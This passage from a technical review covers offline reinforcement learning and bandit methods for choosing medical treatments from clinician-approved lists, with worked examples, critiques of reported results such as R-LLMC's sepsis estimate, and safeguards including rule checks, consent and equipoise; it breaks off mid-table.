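Matsson and colleagues dispense with Q-learning. They take the list *L(s)* from the decision tree described earlier, as the *k* most common treatments in the patient's group. If *μ(a|s)* is the tree's estimate of how often doctors choose treatment *a*, the simplest new policy keeps the doctors' relative preferences and drops everything else:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b \in L(s)} \mu(b \mid s)} \quad \text{for } a \in L(s), \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

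If doctors give three treatments in 50, 30 and 20% of cases and *k* is 2, the two most common treatments are kept and their proportions are rescaled to 62.5 and 37.5%. The outcome-guided version picks the listed treatment with the best average outcome. It does not pass values back from later states, so it cannot learn that a treatment with a slightly worse result now makes the next decision easier, but a clinician can check every number in it by hand.

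A readable model of doctors' choices can be as accurate as a neural network. On the arthritis data, the best readable model added a tree for the first prescription to the two trees for switching. It scored 94.9 at distinguishing the treatments doctors chose, on a scale where 50 is chance, while a neural network given each patient's full history scored 91.8. On the sepsis data, where the decision does not divide as naturally into parts, the network scored slightly higher, at 88.1 against 86.8.

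The arthritis results come from 1,565 patients starting their first advanced drug. The reward is 10 minus a disease activity score. A score of 10 separates low from moderate activity, so a positive value means low activity on average. Matsson and colleagues repeated the whole procedure on 50 random splits of the data.

| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' practice | −1.1 | 779.0 |
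| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406.1 |
| Best outcome among the two most common | 1.2 | 19.2 |
| Best outcome among the three most common | 3.2 | 17.1 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −1.8 | 7.3 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −0.9 | 5.7 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1.3 |

On this estimate, always giving the most common treatment would lower average disease activity from 11.1 to 9.3, just below the threshold. This is the best-supported gain in the table, though the policy ignores outcomes. The gain may be overstated, in part because the most common treatment is often the drug the patient already takes. Patients who stay on a drug may be doing well in ways the registry did not record, which would make staying on it look better than it is.

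Matsson and colleagues warn that unrecorded differences between patients in the same group can inflate the estimated value of the outcome-guided policies. With effective sample sizes below 20, the estimates also vary widely between data splits. The two methods designed for offline learning fared no better, with effective sample sizes below 8. On the sepsis data, batch-constrained Q-learning reached 19.3 and conservative Q-learning 6.5, against 64.1 for the most common treatment. Both methods are meant to stay close to the doctors' choices, but they strayed too far for anyone to judge from the records whether they work.

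### A language model that proposes and a critic that picks

In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) separate proposing from choosing more completely. Their system, R-LLMC, has 25 possible actions on a grid of fluid and vasopressor levels like the AI Clinician's. They trained a small language model to predict what doctors gave next from a written summary of the patient's measurements. Nobody reviewed the model's proposals, so in the terms used earlier the options come from imitation, not from experts.

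At each four-hour decision, the system draws eight proposals at random from the language model's probabilities. Actions can repeat, and the eight draws contain between four and five different ones on average. A separate numerical model, the critic, has learned from the records how each action relates to survival and gives two slightly different estimates of the action's value. The system sets aside proposals on which these estimates disagree strongly and picks the highest-valued of the rest. If the estimates disagree strongly on every proposal, the system chooses from all of them.

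The critic avoids overestimation during training by using a target based on a value fitted only to the actions doctors recorded, never on a maximum that includes unrecorded actions. The fitting penalises an estimate that is too low four times as heavily as one that is too high, which pulls the value towards the better recorded choices. Training this way keeps the rare combination in the earlier table from inflating other values through a maximum. But the critic's estimates are still based on good later choices among recorded actions, while the finished system will choose among the language model's proposals. The two lists do not match exactly, though they would under the list-restricted update.

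#### How far the picks can drift from the proposals

Because the critic ranks the actions in a fixed order, the chance of each final pick has an exact formula. Let *F(a)* be the chance that a single proposal ranks at or below action *a*, and *F⁻(a)* the chance that it ranks strictly below. With *N* proposals,

$$\pi(a) = F(a)^N - F^-(a)^N$$

This is the chance that no proposal ranks above *a*, minus the chance that they all rank below it. If the language model proposes the critic's favourite action 10% of the time, the system picks it with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If the model proposes it 1% of the time, the system picks it 8% of the time. The system can pick an action at most *N* times as often as the model proposes it.

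Pei and colleagues express the overall limit as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, which is zero when they are identical. It cannot exceed

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The limit is about 1.2 for eight proposals, 0.64 for four, and zero for one, because the critic then has nothing to choose between. With eight proposals, the action the system picks is at most about 3.3 times as likely as it was among the proposals, on a geometric average. The limit holds however bad the critic is, so the number of proposals, *N*, can serve as a single control on the influence of the outcome data.

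Even with this limit, the selector may pick actions that the records don't support. The limit measures distance from the language model, which is only an estimate of what doctors do. The model gives some probability to all 25 actions in every state, including actions that no doctor took for a similar patient. The critic's values for those actions are guesses from other patients, and a guess that is too high can put an action at the top of the ranking. Even a rarely proposed action can be likely to come up during a stay, because the test patients had almost ten decisions each on average. If the critic's top-ranked action is always one that makes up 1% of the language model's proposals, 55% of stays with ten decisions would include it at least once. A minimum count would exclude such an action.

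#### What the reported gain is worth

On 500 held-out patients, R-LLMC had an estimated value of 0.881, against 0.667 for a model of the doctors' own choices, a difference of 0.214 (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). Values run from −1 for death to 1 for survival, with later outcomes discounted. R-LLMC also scored higher on a second estimate that relies only on a fitted model of outcomes, 0.685 against 0.567.

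These figures are too good to be plausible. With Pei and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99 and the recorded lengths of stay, a policy that saved every patient would score about 0.92. A score of 0.881 would mean that about 2% of patients die, compared with the 15% who actually died. Better timing of fluids and vasopressors is unlikely to prevent more than four-fifths of deaths from sepsis. The estimate is also unreliable, because the effective sample size was 1.9 patients out of 500 and 47% of the step-by-step weights were capped. The confidence interval understates this uncertainty because it treats the fitted models as fixed.

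The comparisons within the study are more informative. Replacing the language model with a small neural network that also imitated doctors gave an estimate of 0.711 based on outcomes alone, slightly higher than with the language model. The gain therefore comes from the critic's choice among proposals, not from the use of language. Letting the critic choose among all 25 actions gave 0.684 on the same estimate, almost identical to R-LLMC's, but raised the share of capped weights to 92%. Restricting the choice to proposals barely changed this estimate and kept the policy closer to what doctors had done.

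At a second hospital, in Beijing, the researchers left the language model unchanged and retrained the critic on 571 local patients. There the system chose only the vasopressor level, and the researchers blended its choices with the doctors' own so that the records could support the evaluation. The effective sample sizes were adequate, but the estimated gain fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, which is compatible with no benefit.

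### Penalising rare treatments instead of excluding them

Another family of methods leaves every treatment available but lowers the estimated value of those with few recorded cases. *POLAR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a penalty from the reward, and this penalty grows with uncertainty about the treatment's effects. A simplified version subtracts *c*/√*n* from the value of each of the four options in the earlier table, where *n* is the number of recorded cases for that option and *c* sets the strength of the penalty.

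| Option | Cases | No penalty | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.4 | *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 200 | 0.70 | 0.693 | 0.672 | 0.629 |
| Fluids | 150 | 0.74 | 0.732 | 0.707 | 0.658 |
| Vasopressor | 90 | 0.76 | 0.749 | 0.718 | 0.655 |
| Fluids and vasopressor | 3 | 0.85 | 0.792 | 0.619 | 0.273 |

With a weak penalty on rarely used treatments, the selector still chooses the combination that three patients received. With a moderate penalty it chooses the vasopressor, and with a strong one it chooses fluids, merely because doctors gave them more often. A penalty uses more of the information in the records than a threshold does, because it treats 21 cases differently from 2,000. But it doesn't guarantee that a particular treatment will be excluded, and a clinician will find a penalty setting of 0.4 harder to question than a minimum of 20 patients.

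Conservative Q-learning builds the penalty into training. In addition to fitting the usual target, it minimises

$$\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

Here μ gives most weight to the actions that currently look best, π<sub>b</sub> is the clinician policy and λ is the strength of the penalty. Minimising the difference lowers high values that lack support in the records and raises the values of the actions doctors took.

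Nambiar and colleagues tested conservative Q-learning on 1.3 million diabetes visits by 71,863 patients in Singapore. Its recommendations matched the doctors' in 62.5% of visits, against 1.5% for ordinary deep Q-learning. It also copied a habit that the researchers wanted to correct. Doctors had left treatment unchanged in about half of the visits where blood sugar was above target, perhaps for lack of time or expertise. Conservative Q-learning recommended stepping up treatment in 37.8% of such visits, while doctors did so in 40.3%. Reducing λ to a tenth of its value raised the model's figure to 57.5%, and training on fewer examples of the common choices raised it to 73.5%. But training on fewer of these examples also lowered compliance with the rule against starting sulphonylureas in patients over 70, from 98.7% to 95.4%. Unlike an expert who writes the list of options, a penalty on rare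 actions cannot distinguish a treatment that is rare because it is dangerous from one that is rare because doctors are busy.

*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that conservative Q-learning, despite its penalty, may still give high values to actions with little support in the data, and adds a "guarded" version to its comparison.

Batch-constrained Q-learning is usually grouped with these methods, although for separate options such as drugs it works more like a list of allowed options. It estimates how often doctors choose each action and excludes any that is too rare relative to the most common one, both when updating its value estimates and when making the final choice. It is still a standard choice, and *medR* (2026) uses it for sepsis treatment and ventilator settings. With a threshold of 0.3, it would keep the vasopressor in the example,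 because its count of 90 is 45% of the highest count, 200, and drop the combination, at 1.5%. Because the threshold is relative, whether an option passes depends little on how many records it has. The method would exclude an option with 300 cases in a state with 20,000 untreated patients, but could keep both treatments in a state with only two records.

Safe policy improvement takes the doctors' behaviour as the fallback. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), the new policy gives every rarely recorded action exactly the probability that doctors gave it, and optimises only the rest. In the example, the combination would keep its 0.7% share and the vasopressor would receive the other 99.3%. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a variant that takes probability away from rare actions that look worse than the current policy. It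 would leave the combination's share unchanged, because the combination looks better. Copying the doctors' rare choices makes little sense for a selector, because no clinician wants software that recommends an unusual treatment to one patient in 150 on the grounds that colleagues once did so. Deferring in those cases serves the method's purpose and avoids such recommendations.

The guarantee has the same general form as Sharma and colleagues' but is looser. In the problem with 19 regions, the allowance for estimation error would be about 290 instead of 30 by the formula in *More for Less* (2023). The guarantee also assumes that the designer knows the doctors' policy, which in medicine has to be estimated from the same records. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) proved in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* that a guarantee still holds when the policy is estimated,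 and they found little loss of performance in their experiments. Sharma and colleagues found a marked loss on a simulated grid where the expert was careless in a few places. Neither test involved patients, so a hospital cannot assume that an estimated clinician policy is good enough.

Sharma and colleagues also constructed two cases in which penalties fail and a minimum count succeeds. In the first, many records show that an action leads to good results, but each patient then follows a different course, so every later state is rare. A method that penalises uncertainty at each state underrates the action despite ample evidence for it. Treatments for complex patients could easily fit this pattern. In the second, one of ten actions is the best, one is mediocre but popular, and eight are harmful but too rare for the records to show it. Conservative Q-learning copies the popular action when its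 penalty is strong and risks choosing a harmful one when the penalty is weak. A minimum count removes the eight harmful actions and then compares the remaining two on their results.

The designers of these examples chose them to favour exclusion, but they match the job of a selector well. Experts have already decided what is acceptable, so their list should be a hard limit in every update. The selector should then rank only the listed options that have a minimum number of past cases, and a mild penalty can separate options with 25 cases from those with 2,500. None of these methods can establish whether the combination that three patients received is the best treatment, because that would require results from more patients who receive it.

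## Learning which option works while patients are treated

A selector that learns during care can collect results that past records lack. It picks an option for one patient, records the result and adjusts its picks for later patients. Each pick must treat the current patient well and produce information that helps treat later ones, and these aims can conflict. If the selector always picks the option with the best results so far, it may abandon a better one that happened to fail in its first few patients.

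### Two simple rules for trying options

*Epsilon-greedy* choice reserves a fixed share of patients, ε, for random picks. If ε is 10%, the selector works as follows:

1. It calculates each option's success rate so far.
2. For 90% of patients, it gives the option with the highest rate. For the other 10%, it draws an option at random from the list.
3. It adds the result to that option's record.

With four options on the list, the leading one goes to 92.5% of patients and each of the others to 2.5%. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) defines bandits as choosing from a set of actions that may change over time, so the list can differ between patients. The rule's weakness is that it keeps giving a poor option to 2.5% of patients, no matter how often that option has failed.

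*Thompson sampling* gives an option to fewer patients as the evidence against it grows. Varatharajah, Berry and colleagues (2018), in *A Contextual-bandit-based Approach for Informed Decision-making in Clinical Trials*, describe the steps for a treatment that either succeeds or fails:

1. The selector counts successes and failures for each option, starting from one of each.
2. For each new patient, it draws a plausible success rate for every option at random. The more results an option has, the closer the draw will be to its actual record.
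3. It gives the option with the highest draw.
4. It adds the result to that option's counts.

Suppose fluids have worked in 6 of 8 patients and a vasopressor in 1 of 2. The vasopressor has the worse record but only two results, so it still has the higher draw about 24% of the time. If the records were 60 of 80 and 10 of 20, it would have the higher draw about 2% of the time.

Varatharajah and colleagues used data from the International Stroke Trial, in which 19,435 patients received aspirin, heparin, both or neither, to simulate a bandit choosing treatments. They counted a treatment as successful if the patient left hospital alive within two weeks. Compared with random assignment, the bandit raised the share of patients assigned their most suitable treatment by 64.34%. A version that also took account of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, raised it by 72.63%. These figures don't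 show how many lives the method would save, because the "most suitable" treatment may be only slightly better than the others. It is also an estimate, since the trial recorded each patient's outcome under only one treatment.

The version that considered atrial fibrillation ran one bandit for patients with the condition and another for those without it. Adding more characteristics to this approach quickly leaves too few patients in each group. Ten yes-or-no characteristics would create 1,024 groups, with an average of 19 stroke patients in each.

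### When a bandit is enough

A bandit is enough if the result arrives quickly and the treatment doesn't change what later decisions can achieve. The first treatment for *H. pylori* nearly meets both conditions. A test some weeks later shows whether the infection has gone, but a failed course can leave resistant bacteria behind.

Treating low blood pressure meets neither condition if the reward is survival. A unit that admits ten patients a day and waits 30 days for each result will have treated 300 patients before it learns the first one's outcome. Fluids given now also affect whether more fluids will be safe later. Full reinforcement learning can account for such effects, but it has far more to try out, since ten decisions with four options each allow more than a million sequences of treatment.

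Designers can compromise by changing the reward. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) notes that a bandit with a carefully designed reward can approximate full reinforcement learning. For low blood pressure, the reward could be the patient's chance of survival given their state an hour later, as estimated from past records. The bandit would then receive a quick result that reflects some of the later effects, but any error in the estimate would also be an error in the reward.

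Clinicians may override the selector, which can make it harder to learn which treatment works better. Suppose treatments A and B each work in 80% of milder cases and 40% of severe ones, and 40% of patients are severe. The selector recommends A to 100 patients and B to another 100, but clinicians give B to all the severe patients regardless of the recommendation. Recovery rates are then 80% among patients who received A and only 57% among those who received B. If patients are instead grouped by the treatment the selector recommended, 64% recover in both groups.

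*What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* (2026) argues that before choosing an algorithm, designers should decide whether they want to make the best recommendations under present conditions, including clinicians' overrides, or to learn which treatment would be best if the system could assign it directly. A selector that advises clinicians is usually meant for the first goal, so it can learn from results grouped by what it recommended. The hospital should still record both the recommendation and the treatment given.

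### Learning whose advice works

If several physicians each recommend a treatment for every patient, a selector can learn which physicians to follow. The standard method is *EXP4*, whose name stands for exploration, exploitation, exponentiation and experts. It needs only the advice and the results, so it can benefit from something a physician notices at the bedside that no database contains. Beygelzimer, Langford and colleagues (2011), in *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees*, write a variant of it in terms of rewards. Without their additions, each round has four steps:

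1. Every adviser *i* has a weight *w*<sub>i</sub>, and all the weights start equal. For the new patient, adviser *i* gives each option *a* a probability *ξ*<sub>i</sub>(*a*), which is 1 for the recommended option if the adviser names only one.
2. The selector mixes the advice in proportion to the weights and draws an option from the result:

$$p(a) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\xi_i(a)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

3. It observes the reward *r* of the option it gave and divides it by that option's probability. Every other option receives a corrected reward of zero:

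$$\hat r(a) = \frac{r}{p(a)} \text{ for the option given, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

4. It raises the weight of each adviser who supported the successful option, with a learning rate *η* that sets how fast the weights change:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \exp\Big(\eta \sum_a \xi_i(a)\,\hat r(a)\Big)$$

Suppose three physicians have equal weight. Two recommend A and one recommends B, so the selector chooses A with probability 2/3. It chooses A, and the treatment succeeds. The corrected reward is the reward of 1 divided by A's probability of 2/3, or 1.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights of the two physicians who recommended A grow by a factor of *e*<sup>0.15</sup>, or about 1.16. Rescaled to add up to 1, the three weights are about 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30.

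The division compensates for seeing only the chosen option's result. If A would always succeed for such patients, it receives a reward of 1.5 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to its true reward of 1. Without the correction, popular options would accumulate more reward just because the selector tries them more often. If the selector had drawn B and B had succeeded, the corrected reward would have been 3, and the weight of the one expert who proposed B would have risen to 0.40.

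A single result can be misleading. B might also have worked for the first patient, but the physician who recommended it still lost influence. Such errors average out only over many patients.

When advisers give a probability for each option, one patient's result can be used to judge several advisers. *Contextual Bandits with Stochastic Experts* (Sen, Shanmugam and Shakkottai, 2018) reweights the results obtained under one adviser to judge another. Suppose the selector follows an adviser who gives option A a probability of 80% and option B 20%, while a second adviser gives A 40% and B 60%. The result of a patient who receives A then counts half as much towards the second adviser as towards the first, and the result of a patient who receives B counts three times as much.

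### What the regret bound promises

*Regret* is the number of extra failures compared with following the best single adviser throughout. With *T* patients, *K* options and *N* advisers, Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, proves that the expected regret of EXP4 is at most

$$2\sqrt{3}\,\sqrt{T K \ln N} + 1$$

*Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Fixed Expert Advice* (2023) gives a smaller limit, √(2*TK* ln *N*). For three physicians and two options, the two limits are:

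| Patients | Extra failures, Slivkins's limit | Per 100 patients | Extra failures, smaller limit | Per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52 | 52 | 21 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 163 | 16 | 66 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 514 | 5.1 | 210 | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 1,625 | 1.6 | 663 | 0.7 |

The total keeps growing, but the loss per patient shrinks towards zero. This holds even if the treatments' effectiveness changes over time, as it does for antibiotics when resistance spreads. Slivkins proves this for a version of EXP4 in which a success leaves the weights unchanged and a failure lowers the weight of those who recommended the treatment. The proof requires a learning rate suited to the number of patients, which is about 0.014 for 1,000 patients in this example. The worked example used 0.1 only to make it easier to read.

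A small hospital would get little from this guarantee, and a better algorithm would help little. *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (Chase, Ito and Mehalel, 2025) proves that when there are at least as many advisers as options, no method can guarantee better than order √(*TK* log(*N*/*K*)) in the worst case. With fewer advisers than options, the order is √(*TN*), so for three physicians choosing among ten drugs, the limit depends on the number of physicians rather than the number of drugs.

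*Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues, 2024) derives a limit on regret that is lower when advisers agree more. Patients about whom all the advisers agree add nothing to the limit's main term. If physicians disagree about only one patient in ten, that term is roughly a third of what it would be if they disagreed as much about every patient.

The bound does not protect individual patients. EXP4 may give a patient a treatment that two of three physicians advised against, and the bound can still hold if the patient dies as a result. Nor does the bound ensure good results when every physician is wrong. If 60% of the best physician's patients recover and 80% would recover with some other treatment, a selector that reaches 60% still satisfies the bound.

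The bound is also only for the average over the selector's random draws, so an unlucky run can be much worse. Beygelzimer and colleagues' version, *Exp4.P*, adds an adviser that recommends at random and keeps the regret below 6√(*KT* ln(*N*/*δ*)) with probability at least 1 − *δ*. With three physicians, two options and 10,000 patients, there is at least a 95% chance of no more than 1,776 extra failures, or about 18 per 100 patients. This guarantee is too weak to justify using the system without other safeguards.

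Slivkins's proof also assumes that advisers do not change their recommendations in response to the results, but physicians who watch patients recover or die will change their advice. Physicians also work shifts, so a hospital would need one of the versions of EXP4 that allow for absent advisers.

### Biased advisers and local experts

EXP4 is designed to match the best adviser, which helps little if all the advisers share a bias. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents Meta-CMAB, a method that combines the advice instead. Every adviser rates every option, and the selector learns a formula that predicts the result from the ratings. An adviser who is reliably wrong gets a negative weight, so a high rating from that person counts against an option. The best-performing version also explores more when advisers agree or disagree in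 unusual ways.

Abels and colleagues simulated 4 to 128 advisers choosing among 4 to 128 options, with advice ranging from error-free to exactly backwards. On average, Meta-CMAB overtook the best single adviser after about 100 decisions. It failed when all the advice was random, because the ratings were unrelated to the results. When all the advisers were better than chance, a simple average of their ratings did about as well as Meta-CMAB.

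The evaluation of Meta-CMAB also used three sets of human judgements, in which groups of four people decided whether a smile was genuine, how relevant a web page was, or which of six emotions was strongest. Meta-CMAB beat the best person in two of the three sets. On the emotion task, where the people performed similarly and better than chance, the simple average performed best. For the smiles and web pages, the correct answer was often missing, so a fifth person's answer was used instead. In those cases the method was learning to predict another person's opinion, which may have the same bias.

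Combining advice cannot remove a shared error. If each adviser's average squared error is *a* and the part they have in common is *c*, the error of their average is

$$\frac{a-c}{N} + c$$

With *a* at 0.20 and *c* at 0.10, three advisers reduce the error to 0.13, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.10. Negative weights also raise a problem specific to medicine, where a selector should never choose a treatment merely because a bad adviser opposes it. The selector should therefore apply the learned formula only to options that clinicians have accepted for the patient.

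A physician can also be excellent for some patients and poor for others. Suppose a heart specialist chooses correctly for 90% of heart patients and 60% of kidney patients, and a kidney specialist does the reverse. If the two groups are equally large, each specialist chooses correctly 75% of the time, so EXP4 guarantees little more than 75%. Following the matching specialist for each group would give the correct choice 90% of the time.

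In *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making*, Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues (2023) built a decision tree that divides cases into groups and learns separately in each group how to use the advice. They tested it in simulations with 4 or 32 advisers and 1,000 decisions. The cases fell into 1, 4, 16 or 64 regions, and each adviser was randomly assigned to be helpful or deliberately misleading in each region. Ordinary Meta-CMAB failed to learn whenever there was more than one region. The trees did best among the methods that were not given the regions, but their advantage shrank as the number of regions grew. With 64 regions, each contained only about 16 decisions.

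These simulations probably overstate the benefit for hospitals, where few physicians give misleading advice for half of their patients. If regret grows with the square root of the number of patients, splitting them unnecessarily into two equal groups also raises total regret by 41% (a factor of √2). With only one region, the full tree almost matched ordinary Meta-CMAB because it rarely split. A faster version that could not undo its splits did worse. A hospital with a few hundred patients should therefore let clinicians name one or two divisions in advance, such as heart and kidney disease, rather than search for them in the data.

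### Whether chance may decide a treatment

All these methods choose partly at random. The main argument for allowing this is that experts consider every listed option reasonable for the patient, so the treatment already depends on which doctor is on duty. As far as anyone knows, a random choice is no worse for the patient, and it lets doctors compare the options fairly. Ethicists call such honest disagreement among experts *clinical equipoise*, and it is a common justification for randomised trials.

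Varatharajah and colleagues give another reason to change the probability of assigning each treatment as results arrive. A conventional trial keeps these probabilities fixed and makes little use of interim results, so some participants may suffer or die on a treatment that already looks worse. A bandit would give that treatment to fewer participants.

The objection is that options can all be acceptable without being equally good for this patient. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe a case in which pooling opinions gives poor results. In a version adapted to medicine, ten doctors choose between a treatment that always works and one that never does. For each patient, nine recommend the first and one, a different doctor each time, recommends the second. Every doctor is right 90% of the time, but both treatments are on the pooled list, so choosing between them at random with equal probability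 is right only 50% of the time. EXP4 with equal weights would be right 90% of the time, and a majority vote would always be right.

The objection rules out draws with equal odds from a pooled list, but it doesn't rule out chance altogether. It does call for a stricter question to the experts. Each doctor should say whether they would be content for this patient to receive the option by chance, not just whether a colleague could reasonably choose it. The treating doctor and the patient should each be able to remove any option, because the patient may care more than the doctors do about a side effect or an extra week in hospital. If only one option remains, the patient should receive it without a draw.

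Equipoise can also disappear as the selector learns. Once Thompson sampling assigns one option to 95% of patients, the other 5% receive treatments that the evidence suggests are worse. The designers need to decide beforehand how strong that evidence must be before they remove an option.

#### Minimum probabilities

Many designs guarantee every option a minimum chance of selection. Exp4.P does so by adjusting the mixed probabilities:

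$$p(a) = (1 - K p_{\min})\,\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\xi_i(a)}{\sum_i w_i} + p_{\min}$$

With two options and a minimum probability of 10%, the probabilities of 67 and 33% in the worked example become 63 and 37%. The minimum limits how far one lucky result can move the weights, because a corrected reward cannot exceed 1 divided by the minimum, here 10. It also prevents the selector from dropping a good option after a few early failures, which is why Auer and colleagues included some random choice in the first algorithm of this kind. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* mentions that designers may also restrict a bandit to give the final comparison between treatments enough statistical power.

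Giving each option a minimum probability of being chosen can harm patients. If one of two options lowers survival by four percentage points, a 10% minimum means that at least 100 of every 1,000 patients receive it, and about four of them die who would otherwise have lived. The formula that Beygelzimer and colleagues use would set the minimum at 2.6% for 1,000 patients, three physicians and the extra random adviser, which would reduce the additional deaths to about one. Slivkins shows that the bound on expected regret holds without a minimum, so the reasons to set one are more reliable learning and fairer comparisons.

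The minimum must apply only to options on the patient's own list. *K* in the formula is the number of available actions, and a programmer could easily set it to the number of treatments in the whole system. The selector would then occasionally give a patient a drug that nobody had proposed, such as penicillin to someone who is allergic to it.

#### Consent

Patients need to know that chance will influence their treatment, that earlier patients' results will influence the odds, and that they can refuse random assignment and have their doctor choose. A consent form can't give exact odds, because these change with every result, but it can give their range. With two options and a minimum probability of 10% for each, a patient's chance of receiving a given treatment is always between 10% and 90%.

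A patient with dangerously low blood pressure can rarely discuss whether to take part in research. To include such patients, the hospital would need an ethics committee's approval in advance, a rule for when a relative may decide, and a plan for telling the patient afterwards. The rules on research without prior consent differ between countries, and some hospitals may have to limit this kind of learning to patients who can agree beforehand.

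## Safeguards for the list and for the choice

Choosing a treatment at random or by a learned policy is defensible only if every option on the list is acceptable for the patient. A selector that must pick from the list will do so even when the list is bad. No single safeguard covers every failure. For example, a rule that blocks penicillin for an allergic patient does not help a patient whose best drug is missing from the list.

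### No listed option is acceptable

A library may have nothing suitable for a patient, or a test result may change the diagnosis after clinicians have written the list. The selector still returns the highest-valued option, and its output may look normal. A best value of 0.30 may mean that the list is bad or that the patient will probably die under any treatment, so setting a minimum value cannot distinguish between these cases.

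Experiments with other models that choose from supplied answers suggest that software is poor at noticing when the correct option is missing. These models did not learn from treatment outcomes, and many of the questions were about diagnosis, but the task is similar. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models. One experiment replaced the correct answer with "none of the above", and another kept the correct answer and added an option to abstain. Most models did poorly in both, and high accuracy on ordinary questions did not guarantee better results.

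The treating clinician should therefore confirm that at least one option is acceptable before the selector runs. The form needs two ways to refuse, because "none of these is acceptable" calls for a new option, whereas "I can't tell which is best" calls for another test or a senior colleague. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) similarly distinguishes an instruction to abstain when no choice is correct from an instruction to abstain when unsure. Wording also matters for software. *CLEAR* (2026) gave 17 models "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance" as an alternative to choosing an answer. Even when the models reasoned step by step, they did not consistently ask for assistance more often than chance.

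Designers can test any automatic check by removing the acceptable options from a sample of lists, but they also need to count false alarms. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026), a simulation study of early drug trials, recommends reporting both correct decisions to give no dose and the probability of stopping wrongly. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 lists contain no acceptable option. A check that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the good lists raises 135 alarms, of which only 40 are genuine, so clinicians would soon learn to dismiss them.

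### A listed option is contraindicated for this patient

A library or a list inferred from records may contain a drug that this patient must not have. A pharmacist may notice, but people tend to rely too much on automated advice, so the error could go unnoticed until the patient reacts to the drug.

Before the system chooses, a rule check removes options that conflict with the patient's allergies, organ function, pregnancy or other drugs. Each rule needs three possible results: allowed, forbidden and unknown. If nobody has measured a patient's kidney function, the system should leave metformin out of the ranking until the result arrives and name the missing test.

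The system should check the chosen option again when it is ordered. By then a new laboratory result may have arrived, or a colleague may have prescribed an interacting drug. The order also specifies a product and a dose, whereas the list may have named only a type of treatment. If this check blocks the chosen option, the system should rebuild the list and choose again. Moving straight to the runner-up is unsafe because the same fact may rule it out too.

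Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, describe a system with a gate of this kind and a *digital twin*, a model that simulates how a patient would respond to treatment. The gate checks for implausible vital signs, excessive doses, forbidden drug combinations and poor data. In their simulator, critically low oxygen makes the system switch to a conservative treatment and consult an expert. A conservative treatment may not be safe for a patient who is short of oxygen, so clinicians need to specify the fallback for each emergency.

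*Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation* (Qin, Sood and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to the records of 587 patients with ovarian cancer. It reports 100% compliance with the safety rules for all five methods compared, including those with the lowest predicted benefit. The rules listed for these patients required them to have a valid disease stage and tumour status, be between 18 and 90 years old, and be fit enough to care for themselves. These rules concern the patient, not the drug, so perfect compliance is weak evidence that the treatments were safe.

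Other designs weigh rules instead of enforcing them. Tao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Delphi*, combine a network's values for sepsis treatments with if-then rules. Some rules come from guidelines, and the researchers extracted others from a trained network. One example recommends a medium dose of vasopressor if blood pressure is low and lactate is high:

1. A mean arterial pressure of 55 mmHg meets the condition "low" to a degree of 0.9, and a lactate of 3.8 mmol/L meets "high" to a degree of 0.7.
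2. The program multiplies these to get 0.63, the degree to which the rule applies.
3. It multiplies the result by the rule's learned weight, here 0.8, which gives the treatment a support of 0.50.
4. Another learned step balances this support against the network's values and picks the treatment.

Tao and colleagues argue that such rules leave room for rare but effective treatments, which methods that penalise rare actions tend to suppress. The rules suit advice that has exceptions but not absolute prohibitions, because training can lower a rule's weight until a high learned value outweighs it. A designer should remove forbidden options and use weighted rules for cautions that a clinician could reasonably override.

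No patient has received treatment on Delphi's advice. Tao and colleagues trained it on 16,753 recorded courses of intensive care and tested it on another 4,189. Eight intensive care physicians also rated decisions for 50 recorded patients without being told whether they came from Delphi or the original doctors. They gave Delphi 5.01 out of 7 for safety and the doctors 4.54, and would have adopted 84% of Delphi's decisions and 78% of the doctors'. But they spent 12.1 seconds on each of Delphi's decisions and 4.2 on each of the doctors'. Delphi's may have come with more explanation, which could have let the physicians guess the source. When they rejected Delphi's advice, the most common reason (30%) was that it left out a key factor, and no rule can check a factor that is missing from the data.

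### The patient is unlike those in the data

A selector's value estimates come from recorded patients, so they are guesses for a patient who resembles none of them. One way to detect these guesses is to train several models from different random starting points and compare their estimates. Suppose five models assign these values to two options:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean | Spread divided by mean |
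|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
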